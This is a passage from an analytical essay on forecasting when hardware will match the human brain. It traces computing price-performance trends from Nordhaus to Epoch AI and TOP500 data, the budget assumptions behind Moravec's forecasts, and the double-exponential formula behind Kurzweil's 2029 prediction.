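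Almost all of that fall came after a sharp break, which Nordhaus's statistical test dates to 1944, although neighbouring years fit nearly as well. In the century before the Second World War, efficiency improved by perhaps a factor of ten, according to an earlier version of the study, Nordhaus (2001), *The Progress of Computing*. Electronic computers then brought rapid improvement, starting about twenty years before Moore first wrote about chips.

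The pace after the break was uneven. Nordhaus's rates imply that computing became ten times cheaper every 5.1 years from 1945 to 1955, every 10.7 years from 1975 to 1985, and every 3.1 years over the next ten years. He could not explain the slowdown. Sandberg and Bostrom fitted a figure of 5.6 years to his 2001 data from 1940 onwards, the same as their own figure, but both are averages over periods in which the pace varied widely.

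Comparing a nineteenth-century adding machine with a modern computer requires a chain of different speed tests, and their errors could add up. Nordhaus checked this by having a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. In this direct test, the computer was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as fast as a person, compared with 4.1 × 10¹¹ in his index. His figures for machines before 1945 are much rougher, and some estimates differ by a factor of three, but an error of that size is too small to explain the break in the trend.

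### What has happened since 2008

Dennard scaling ended around 2005. Transistors kept shrinking, but their power use no longer fell in proportion. Clock speeds stalled because faster chips would have overheated. Manufacturers instead put several processors, or cores, on each chip, which helps only when a program can divide its work among them.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 by matching CPU prices to scores on standard test programs. The average time for computing to become ten times cheaper was 5.1 years from 2000 to 2005, 11 years from 2005 to 2015, and 71 years from 2015 to 2022. Much of the last figure comes from one of the four tests, the time to finish a single floating-point task, because that kind of performance became more expensive. The other three tests average about 26 years. Chip shortages after 2020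 may have worsened the slowdown, but it began earlier.

The fall in price slowed less for GPUs. By Coyle and Hampton's rates, the decade time for GPUs rose from 7.0 years in 2006–2015 to 12.3 years in 2015–2022. When they combined the two kinds of chip into one price index, the decade time after 2015 ranged from 12 to 54 years, depending on how quickly they assumed users had moved to GPUs. A single figure for the price of computing therefore no longer means much unless it is for a specified kind of work.

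The percentages in these studies are easy to misread because they are logarithmic growth rates. Coyle and Hampton's 8% a year for GPUs uses base-10 logarithms, so it means 0.08 orders of magnitude a year, or tenfold in about 12 years. Ordinary growth of 8% a year would take about 30 years to reach tenfold. Nordhaus uses natural logarithms, so his 64% a year after 1980 is equivalent to ordinary growth of 90% a year.

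For AI chips, Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, a decade time of 5.8 years. Its 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year corresponds to decade times of 7.5 to 4.5 years. The 5.8-year figure is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's central estimate, but it rests on only twelve quarters of uneven growth. Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over a longer period, the rate is similar. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016, which implies a decade time of 5.7 years.

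Both comparisons use the peak speeds on manufacturers' data sheets and the price of the chip alone. Real programs run slower, and a working computer also needs memory, networking, cooling and a building.

Growth in supercomputer speed has slowed too. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* says it began to tail off in 2008, while *Green HPC* (2024) identifies a clear break in the second half of 2013. According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), speeds still grew exponentially after 2013, but only in line with Moore's law.

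In November 2020, the 500 machines on the TOP500 list had a combined speed of 2.43 exaflops (2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s), and TOP500 (2020) described the growth curve as flattening. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports a total of 19.57 exaflops in November 2026, which means combined speed grew at a rate of tenfold every 6.6 years. The slowest machine on the list improved much less, from 1.32 to 2.857 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop), a rate of tenfold every 18 years.

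In June 2008 the fastest supercomputer was Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, with a speed of 1.026 petaflops. The fastest is now LineShine, in Shenzhen, at 2.198 exaflops. If the top speed had kept growing at its earlier rate, it would now be nearly 100 exaflops, more than 40 times LineShine's speed.

The November 2026 list is also the most static since the ranking began, with a record low of 27 new systems and no change in the top ten (TOP500, 2026). In ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the organisers argue that this is because growth has moved to AI data centres, whose owners are buying up the available chips and memory, and not because technical progress is lacking. Five American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The shift to AI data centres explains the recent lull well, but it cannot explain a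 slowdown that began by 2013, long before the AI boom.

| Trend | Period | Decade time in years | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2000 | 6.8 | *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* |
| Speed of one computer (MIPS) | up to 2008 | 7.1 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| MIPS per dollar | up to 2008 | 5.6 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Floating-point performance per dollar | up to 2008 | 7.7 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
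| Memory per dollar | up to 2008 | 4.8 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Calculations per dollar | 1945–1980 | 6.2 | Nordhaus |
| Calculations per dollar | 1980–2006 | 3.6 | Nordhaus |
| CPU performance per dollar | 2015–2022 | 71 (26 without one test) | Coyle and Hampton |
| GPU performance per dollar, 32-bit | 2015–2022 | 12.3 | Coyle and Hampton |
| AI chip performance per dollar, adjusted for precision | 2023–2025 | 5.8 | Epoch AI |
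| Speed of TOP500 supercomputers | 1993–2008 | 3.7 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Combined speed of the TOP500 | 2020–2026 | 6.6 | TOP500, Tom's Hardware |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 | Epoch AI |

Sandberg and Bostrom's range of 3.5 to 8.7 years has therefore held for AI chips since 2023 but failed for CPUs. For GPUs it held until about 2015 and then failed, at least for 32-bit arithmetic.

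### Counting shorter numbers

A computer stores each number as a string of bits, and operations on shorter strings need less circuitry. The TOP500 ranking uses 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven, and notes that newer GPUs often work faster in less precise formats. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, and a 4-bit number only 16. Neural networks can often work with such coarse numbers because each result combines many inputs, so small rounding errors tend to cancel out.

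A machine's rating depends heavily on the number format used. Lux, a new supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, can perform 317 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, 20 exaflops with 8-bit numbers and 40 exaflops with 4-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). The highest rating is 126 times the lowest, which changes the hardware date by almost 12 years for a forecaster using a decade time of 5.6 years.

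The precision of the arithmetic can also change which machine is fastest. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives results for a second test, which lets computers do part of the work at lower precision. The American machine El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflops on this test, over nine times its 64-bit score. LineShine, which has no specialised low-precision chips, scores 7.92 exaflops and drops to fourth place.

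Comparing an old computer's 64-bit speed with a new one's 4-bit speed exaggerates growth. From Roadrunner in 2008 to Lux in 2026, 64-bit speed rose about 300-fold, or tenfold every 7.4 years. Using Lux's 4-bit rating instead makes the increase for the same two machines 39,000-fold, or tenfold every 4.0 years.

Changing to a shorter number format adds a one-time jump, but a series of such changes can look like steady growth. Using the same format throughout largely avoids this problem. Coyle and Hampton used only 32-bit figures because earlier work by Epoch AI had found similar trends in each format.

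Epoch AI's newer figures adjust for shorter number formats by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each. Lux's 8-bit and 4-bit ratings are then both 1.6 × 10²⁰ bit-operations per second. But its 64-bit rating is only an eighth of that, so the adjustment does not fully remove the advantage of short formats. Some of the 49% annual growth may come from chips doing more of their arithmetic in shorter formats.

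The right number format for a brain estimate depends on what the computer has to do. Sandberg and Bostrom cite geometrical arguments that a synapse stores 3 to 5 bits, so short numbers might be enough for a model that only adds up synaptic signals. A detailed simulation that solves equations for each neuron's voltage over thousands of small time steps would probably need longer numbers, because rounding errors can accumulate. Most brain estimates in FLOP/s do not specify a format.

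### Whether the growth can continue

The debate is over when exponential growth will end. Sandberg and Bostrom presume that it will break at some point. *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (Végh, 2017) cites an analysis by Denning and Lewis in which Moore's law follows an S-curve, rising steeply and then levelling off.

The simplest reason to expect Moore's law to end is that transistors are made of atoms and so can't keep shrinking forever. At the 5-nanometre stage of chip manufacturing, they are about 30 atoms across, according to *Climbing down Charney's ladder* (2020). Transistor counts were still doubling then, but clock speeds and power use had already levelled off.

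Heat is the more immediate problem. A 2004 study by DeBenedictis, which Sandberg and Bostrom discuss, concluded that heat would be the main obstacle for massively parallel computers beyond the next 10 to 20 years, and that their speeds would end up between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOP/s. LineShine, the fastest machine of 2026, is near the bottom of that range and draws 42.2 megawatts, about as much power as two million human brains.

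Computers are still far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. LineShine uses about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, nearly seven billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature. Even if each operation erases ten thousand bits, efficiency could in principle improve by a factor of several hundred thousand. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, projected past trends in energy efficiency and found that the projections increasingly approached or passed this limit after 2050. Progress beyond the limit would slow unless computers used reversible logic, which avoids erasing information.

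Rising costs could end the trend before physical limits do. A speaker whose remarks the National Academies published illustrated this with a calculation. If manufacturers fit four times as many devices onto each square centimetre of a silicon wafer every three years, and processing the wafer costs about the same as before, the cost per device falls 37% a year, or tenfold every 5 years. If the processing cost doubled every three years, the same tenfold fall would take 10 years. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise thought that rising factory costs, weaker demand or longer development times were more likely to end the growth than a lack of new technology.

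Adding more processors gets around some of these limits, but not all. The part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits the gain from extra processors (Amdahl's law). If that part is one thousandth of the work, even LineShine's 13.8 million cores cannot run the program more than a thousand times faster than one core. Moving data also limits speed. On a test that resembles data-heavy scientific work, LineShine reaches only 22 petaflops, 1% of its headline speed. Brains work in parallel, which helps a simulation use many processors, but those processors still have to pass signals to one another.

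The usual reply is that predictions of an end to this growth have confused one technology with computing as a whole. Nordhaus lists seven successive stages: manual calculation, mechanical devices, electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that growth has stayed fairly stable through several such changes, so the limits of current chips are no strong reason to expect it to stop. They add that companies with a lot to lose if it stops will spend heavily to keep it going.

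This is a good argument against treating the limits of silicon as the limits of computing, but it does not show that a replacement will arrive on time. Mechanical calculators improved slowly for decades before electronics replaced them. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom listed possible successors to conventional semiconductors, including optical, superconducting and molecular computers, yet the ten fastest machines of 2026 all still run on semiconductor processors. Price-performance kept rising because of a move from general-purpose chips to specialised ones, and some of the gains from that move cannot be repeated. For example, designers who have already gone from 64-bit to 4-bit numbers can halve the length only twice more.

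The AI boom has removed one danger that worried Sandberg and Bostrom, weak demand for faster chips, but it also keeps prices up. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia earns relatively high margins on the chips that account for most of the industry's spending, and it estimates that the price of the company's H100 fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers more than twice as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold in late 2025, partly because they count what Google pays to have it made, which excludes the profit an outside buyer would have to pay.

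## The price of the computer: from a billion dollars to a thousand

A hardware date depends on the budget as well as on how fast computing power per dollar grows. The formula uses the threshold C and the budget B only as the ratio C / B, the computing power each dollar has to buy, so multiplying the budget by ten moves the date as far as dividing the threshold by ten. Suppose one forecaster estimates the brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ operations per second and assumes a budget of $1,000, while another estimates 10¹⁷ and assumes $1 million. Their estimates of the brain differ by a factor of a thousand, but both need 10¹¹ operations per second per dollar, so they arrive at the same year.

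Forecasters often build the budget into the graph, where readers can easily miss it. The chart *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* in Moravec (1998) shows how many MIPS $1,000 of computer provides, so anyone who reads a date off that curve is assuming a $1,000 budget.

### How Moravec's budget shrank

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) described how and why his forecasts changed. In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹² operations per second. AI researchers, whose machines could then perform about 10⁶, thought the estimate horribly pessimistic. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed only theoretical breakthroughs.

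Moravec's 1974 write-up included a chart of transistor prices, which had fallen from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. Intel had started making a computer on a single chip, and a million of these connected might supply the 10¹² operations. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo Moon programme could build such a machine in about ten years for a few billion dollars.

By the end of the 1970s it was clear that nobody would fund an Apollo project for AI. Moravec now hoped for an effort on the scale of the weapons laboratories, which would produce a supercomputer with the necessary power in about 20 years. His threshold seems to have stayed the same. His essay from that period, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, called the machines then in use a hundred thousand to a million times too slow.

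By the mid-1980s, AI research seemed unlikely to get even a supercomputer. Moravec switched to his retina method, which put the brain at 10¹³ calculations per second, and predicted that a $10,000 computer would match it by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of neuron count, which raised the estimate to 10¹⁴, and he cut the budget to $1,000. Both changes pushed the date later, but new data showed that computing costs were falling faster than before, so his forecast was still about 2030.

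The formula can separate the effects of these changes. Moravec's transistor prices fell a hundredfold every ten years, which gives a decade time of 5 years. The table uses that rate throughout and takes "a few billion" to mean $3 billion. It prices a supercomputer at $10 million, the figure *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) gives for supercomputers of the mid-1960s.

| Forecast made | Threshold (operations per second) | Budget | Hardware date | Years added by new threshold | Years added by new budget | Actual change in years |
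|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | $3 billion | about 1984 | – | – | – |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | $10 million | late 1990s | 0 | 12 | about 15 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | 5 | 15 | 20 to 30 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | about 2030 | 5 | 5 | 0 to 10 |

Over the period, the threshold rose by a factor of 100 and the budget fell by a factor of 3 million. At a constant growth rate, the first change adds 10 years to the forecast and the second adds 32. Moravec's date therefore moved about 46 years later mostly because he kept lowering his estimate of what anyone would pay. New price data mattered most in the last revision. Without them, the higher threshold and smaller budget would have pushed the date to between 2030 and 2040.

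Some of these were good predictions about hardware. The fastest supercomputer had passed 10¹² operations per second by December 1997, almost exactly on Moravec's schedule from the late 1970s. In 2004, by Moravec's account, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations per second, his threshold from the mid-1980s. That machine cost 600 times his $10,000 budget. If the cost of computing fell tenfold every 5 years, the same power would cost $10,000 about 14 years later, in 2018, close to the early end of his range.

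Moravec later became more cautious about the growth rate. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) put personal computers a millionfold short of the brain and expected the gap to close in two or three decades at the current pace. By 2009 the gap was only ten-thousandfold, but he still expected closing it to take 20 or 30 years. The implied time for a tenfold improvement had risen from 3.3–5 years to 5–7.5 years. In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, an AI Impacts article, Grace (2015) noted the longer forecast and knew of no evidence for a slowdown. Coyle and Hampton's later figures show a slowdown for CPUs after 2005.

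Moravec had good reason to expect small budgets, because he had watched them shrink. AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. By the 1990s many worked on personal computers costing a few thousand dollars. Moravec pointed out that spending per machine fell as fast as the price of computation, so AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS until around 1990, when researchers stopped moving to cheaper machines.

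### What an artificial worker is worth

Moravec argued for a price of $1,000 because he thought an artificial human makes economic sense only once it costs less than a real one. Until then, he wrote in a passage that Grace quotes, owners of supercomputers would keep them for scientific problems that nothing else could solve.

The principle is reasonable, but it does not imply a price of $1,000. Grace calculated that a $1,000 machine that lasts a few years and works 40 hours a week costs $0.16 an hour, while its work could earn at least several hundred times as much. An employer would buy one long before the price fell that low. Grace expected someone to build a human-level AI by the time it cost about $1 million, which brings Moravec's date forward by a bit over a decade.

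The $1 million is based on a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid about $50 an hour. The machine would have to work 20,000 hours, or about 18 hours a day, to earn that much. At 40 hours a week it would earn only about $312,000. Sandberg's 2014 model of brain emulation also uses roughly $1 million as the price at which an emulation starts to compete with human labour, though he did not derive it from wages. Using $312,000 instead of $1 million shifts the date by only half a decade.

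All these figures concern when artificial workers would be worth buying in large numbers. The first one could arrive much earlier, because a government or company might pay far more than a worker's wages to show that it could be done. Sandberg allowed for this by drawing an emulation project's budget at random from $1 million to $1 billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely. He also noted that a project could use less computing power by running its emulation slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, a $1 million computer could run an emulation that would need a $1 billion computer at full speed, although it would be too slow to be useful as a worker.

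Chess is a precedent for spending more on a computer than its work is worth. Moravec attributed the exceptional computing power devoted to chess to the game's prestige, which attracted large computer companies. When playing chess, IBM's Deep Blue had nearly 30,000 times the computing power of a 1997 personal computer.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether, if computing power set the pace of AI, funders should fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied that giving all the equipment to 1% of AI sites would increase each site's computing power a hundredfold, worth about seven years of progress, but that the political backlash would probably cut funding by 90%.

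He then worked out a simple model in which a thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and each use a computer that costs the same, including support. The computers start at 100 MIPS, the threshold for human-level AI is 10⁸ MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. Human-level AI then arrives in year 20. If funders keep only ten researchers and give each a computer costing $10 million a year, the hardware is ready in year 14.

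Moravec doubted that the second plan would work. He thought ten people could not get through enough trial and error in that time. Even if they did, few uses would justify $10 million a year, so most people would have to wait several more years for the price to fall. Hanson objected that the model needed to specify how the number of successful trials depended on both people and machines. If large teams worked as efficiently as small ones, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec's assumption of a small budget therefore depended partly on the view that developing AI software needed many people experimenting for many years.

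### Buying and renting

A purchase budget also requires assuming how long the computer will last and how many hours it will work. Pricing by the hour avoids this and allows a direct comparison with wages. In April 2015, Grace put the price of computing at about $10⁻¹³ per hour for each FLOP/s. At that price, hardware matching Moravec's estimate for the brain, which she converted to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, cost $3 an hour, and hardware matching Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s cost $1,000 an hour. Hardware matching Moravec's estimate became cheaper than a worker paid $100 an hour in about 2009. Grace remarked that if Moravec's figure was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have happened.

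Renting has since become cheaper, though not steadily. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a one-year contract for an Nvidia H100 cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second at its peak, so five of them reach 10¹⁶ for about $12 an hour. Part of the fall from $1,000 may come from counting operations on shorter numbers. Buying the five chips at the 2025 price of $26,000 each would cost $130,000, not including servers, a building or electricity. A forecaster with $1,000 could buy less than a twentieth of one chip, or rent all five for 85 hours at the contract rate. Whether $1,000 is enough for 10¹⁶ operations per second therefore depends on whether the forecast is about buying the computer or renting it for about two working weeks.

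Rents also depend on demand, so they can rise even while the technology improves. The same H100 contract had cost $1.70 in October 2025. The increase over those five months undid about ten months of progress at the recent rate for AI chips, a tenfold improvement every 5.8 years. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents for the newer H200 rose 160% between January and the autumn of 2026, and that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Swings of this size matter in a forecast for the next year or two, though not in a long-term one.

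### What companies spend on one site

A budget of $10 billion is seven orders of magnitude larger than one of $1,000. For their table of dates, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that a tenfold improvement takes 3.7 years for supercomputers and 6.4 years for ordinary computers. At those rates, the larger budget brings forward the date when sufficient hardware is available by 26 to 45 years, with the same estimate of the brain's computing power.

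Companies now spend more than $10 billion on a single site. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates the capital cost of an Amazon data centre in Indiana at $39.3 billion in October 2026, for 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, and projects that it will reach $72.9 billion by early 2028. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis cost $35.8 billion when it had 946 megawatts. The site has since grown to 1,246 megawatts and is the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's data. At the same cost per megawatt, the larger site would cost about $47 billion.

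Other estimates are similar. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts a one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) AI campus at about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. Some announced prices are much lower. Meta describes its one-gigawatt site in Indiana as a $10 billion investment (Paul, *Meta begins construction of $10 billion Indiana data center*). That is close to the third of Van Nieuwerburgh's figure that pays for property and power, so it probably leaves out most of the chips.

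A budget of $39.3 billion is 7.6 orders of magnitude above $1,000. Adjusting Moravec's date of about 2030 for that budget gives a hardware date between 1981 and 2002. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that useful computing power grows in proportion to spending. Moravec did not find this in 1992, when he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. Slow communication between the processors limited the machine's effective speed to about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS for the computer on his desk.

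According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a data centre can run many workloads at once or divide its capacity among users, so today's owners are not spending $39 billion on one artificial human either. New Carlisle performs about 1.6 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, 1.6 million times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, at a cost of about $24,000 for each brain's worth. Moravec was therefore right that a computer doing one person's work would have to be cheap, but he did not foresee that companies would buy more than a million brains' worth at a time.

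Nor does the budget have to stay fixed, as it does in the formula. If spending also grows exponentially, the two growth rates add:

**1 / combined decade time = 1 / decade time of price-performance + 1 / decade time of the budget**

Van Nieuwerburgh reports that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to a projected $800 billion or more in 2026, a rate of tenfold every 6.6 years or so. The price-performance of AI chips improves tenfold every 5.8 years, so the computing power bought each year would grow tenfold every 3.1 years. The largest single sites have grown even faster. The leading data centres of mid-2024 had the computing power of 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), while Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of 1.475 million. At 5.8 years per tenfold gain, better price-performance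 would explain less than a threefold increase over that time, and higher spending would have to account for the rest.

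## Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029

Like Moravec, Ray Kurzweil asked when $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain has. Unusually, his model treats growing worldwide spending on computing as a cause of faster improvement in price-performance, so each tenfold gain takes less time than the last. The model gives a date of about 2023 for the hardware. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029, allowing the years in between for developing the software.

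Kurzweil measures human-level AI by the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Judges hold typed conversations with a computer and with people, and try to tell which is which. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass by 2029, and he repeated the date in 2005 and 2024. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he took a valid pass to mean that a machine has mastered language and common sense as people have.

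### The growth formula

Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 famous calculating machines from the twentieth century. On a graph marked in powers of ten, the points curved upwards instead of forming a straight line. By his reading, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the turn of the century. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, matched the data with this formula:

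**S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)**

S is the number of calculations per second (cps) that $1,000 buys. The ratio 20.40/6.00 is 3.4, so the first term of the exponent starts at 6 in 1900 and grows by a factor of 3.4 every century. For 2023, that term is 6 × 3.4^1.23, or about 27.03. Subtracting 11 gives an exponent of 16.03, so $1,000 buys about 10¹⁶ cps. For 2026, the exponent is 17.04.

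| Year | cps for $1,000 | Decade time in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 13.6 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 7.4 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 4.0 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 3.0 years |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 years |
| 2029 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.8 years |

This is double exponential growth, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil explains it by feedback. Let V be the computing power a dollar buys and W the world's accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that better computers help engineers learn faster, so W grows at a rate proportional to V. Those two assumptions alone produce ordinary exponential growth, like compound interest. He then adds N, the resources people devote to computing, which also grow exponentially:

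**V = c₁W**

**dW/dt = c₂NV, where N = c₃e^(c₄t)**

The solution has one exponential inside another:

**W = W₀ × exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t))**

Kurzweil sees computing as an example of a broader "law of accelerating returns", in which each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technological, produces tools that speed up the next. Any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off, and then another takes over. He counted five such technologies in computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the growth.

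The feedback argument gives a reason why growth might accelerate, but the numbers in the formula do not come from it. A factor of 3.4 per century is 1.2% a year, which in the equations is c₄, the growth rate of resources for computing. Yet according to AI Impacts, Kurzweil's 2005 book projects that annual spending on computation will rise from more than $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030, which is nearly 10% a year. With that value for c₄, the curve would bend upwards far more sharply than his data do. The formula is a curve fitted to 49 machines, and the equations separately show how a curve of that general shape could arise.

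The shape of the curve also depends on how existing knowledge affects the growth of new knowledge. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil notes that if knowledge grew at a rate proportional to its own square, it would become infinite at a finite date. He rejects this because matter and energy seem to be finite, and because the trends so far fit a double exponential.

Nordhaus's larger collection of 253 devices supports only part of the curve. Kurzweil's formula implies that computing per dollar improved about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, but Nordhaus found rapid growth only from the 1940s onwards. With few data points, a nearly flat line followed by a steep one can look like a smooth upward curve. However, Nordhaus also found faster growth after 1980 than in the decades before, so Kurzweil had some reason in 2001 to think growth was speeding up.

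### The formula and actual prices

Kurzweil's own later figures are well below what the formula predicts. His 2024 book reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005. The formula predicts an increase of about 220,000 times over the same period, roughly twenty times the increase he reports.

The acceleration also did not occur. Kurzweil gave a doubling time of one year in 2001 and sixteen months in 2024. The newer book describes long-run price-performance as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic graph, which means exponential growth at a constant rate. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blogger's review of the book, fits a line to the book's chart and gets a doubling every 18.4 months over 80 years.

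The formula predicts that $1,000 will buy 1.1 × 10¹⁷ cps in 2026. At its 2025 price of about $26,000, Nvidia's H100 graphics processor provides 7.7 × 10¹³ 8-bit operations per second per $1,000. That is about 1,400 times less than the formula predicts for 2026 and roughly what it predicted for 2016. The comparison favors Kurzweil because it counts operations on short 8-bit numbers and excludes the price of the rest of the computer. Newer chips offer more performance per dollar, but at the recent rate for AI chips, a tenfold improvement every 5.8 years, a 1,400-fold improvement takes about 18 years.

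An assumption in the 2001 essay makes the forecast more optimistic than it looks. Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onwards are for the kind of calculation a neural network performs at each connection. He assumed these calculations were at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor, particularly on digitally controlled analog circuits, and he equated the factor of 100 with about six years of progress.

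Without this discount, the formula's value for 2026 falls to about 10¹⁵ cps, which is still 14 times what the H100 provides. The date at which $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ cps moves from 2023 to about 2029. This matches Kurzweil's date for human-level AI only by coincidence, since he did not derive 2029 this way. It is unclear where the discount enters the calculation, because Kurzweil fitted the formula to twentieth-century machines doing ordinary arithmetic, and it contains no jump at 2000. The H100's rating already includes at least part of the factor of 100, because it is based on 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind of calculation suited to neural networks. Applying the full discount to the H100 would count that part twice.

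### Hardware first, then software

People often mistake 2029 for the year Kurzweil expected hardware to become fast enough for human-level AI. In 1999, he put the threshold at 20,000 trillion operations per second. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Croatian reprint of a Popular Mechanics article, writes that Kurzweil expected human-level AI once technology could perform one trillion operations per second, and that he predicted this for 2029. But the fastest supercomputer had passed that speed by the end of 1997.

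In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain has in 2019, ten years before human-level AI. The formula in his 2001 essay moved the hardware date to about 2023, although another passage has personal computers matching the brain around 2020. Kurzweil's Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) predicts that the hardware will match the brain around 2020 and that the software will be largely mastered by 2029. By 2029, he expected the average personal computer to have the computing power of 1,000 brains.

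In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil said that many observers accepted that the hardware would exist in about twenty years, but were more divided over whether anyone would have the software.

Kurzweil's main answer was to copy the brain's design. Researchers would freeze a brain around the time of death, cut it into very thin slices, and record every neuron, connection and concentration of signalling chemicals. He thought in 2001 that this was already possible but too slow. Later, robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries of a living brain and scan it from inside. Engineers would work out the methods each region uses and build them into a machine. They would not need to see every connection, because each region is highly repetitive.

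Kurzweil pointed to more exponential trends to argue that the brain could be reverse-engineered in time for human-level AI by 2029. According to AI Impacts, he wrote in his 2005 book that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that the size of brain databases was doubling about as fast. He often compared reverse-engineering the brain with the Human Genome Project. At the speeds available when that project began, reading the genome would have taken thousands of years, but it finished on schedule because the technology kept improving.

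The comparison is weaker than it first appears because neuroscientists have no measure of how well they understand a brain region, whereas genome researchers could count the letters they had read out of a known total. A doubling of scanning data therefore does not imply a doubling of understanding. In 2001 Kurzweil considered scanning from inside the brain the most practical way to capture all the important detail, but he expected the tiny robots this required to be viable only by 2030, a year after the AI they were supposed to make possible.

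The 2001 essay also suggests another route, training large neural networks. Kurzweil expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s, and people could then have them read all the world's literature. This route looks much more like what happened, since companies built large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text.

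His account of the software changed accordingly. The 2024 book attributes recent progress to networks with many layers, which became practical only in the mid-2010s, when computing power and training examples were cheap enough. By its figures, the price-performance of computing had risen about 2.8-billion-fold since 1969. In this version, cheap hardware still leads to AI, but by making training affordable.

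### A falling threshold and a fixed date

Kurzweil's thresholds and hardware dates have moved several times, while his date for human-level AI has not:

| Where he gave it | Threshold (cps) | When $1,000 buys it | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 book | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2019 | 2029 |
| 2001 essay | 2 × 10¹⁶ | about 2023 | 2029 (in a bet made in 2002) |
| 2005 book | 10¹⁶ | about 2023 | 2029 |
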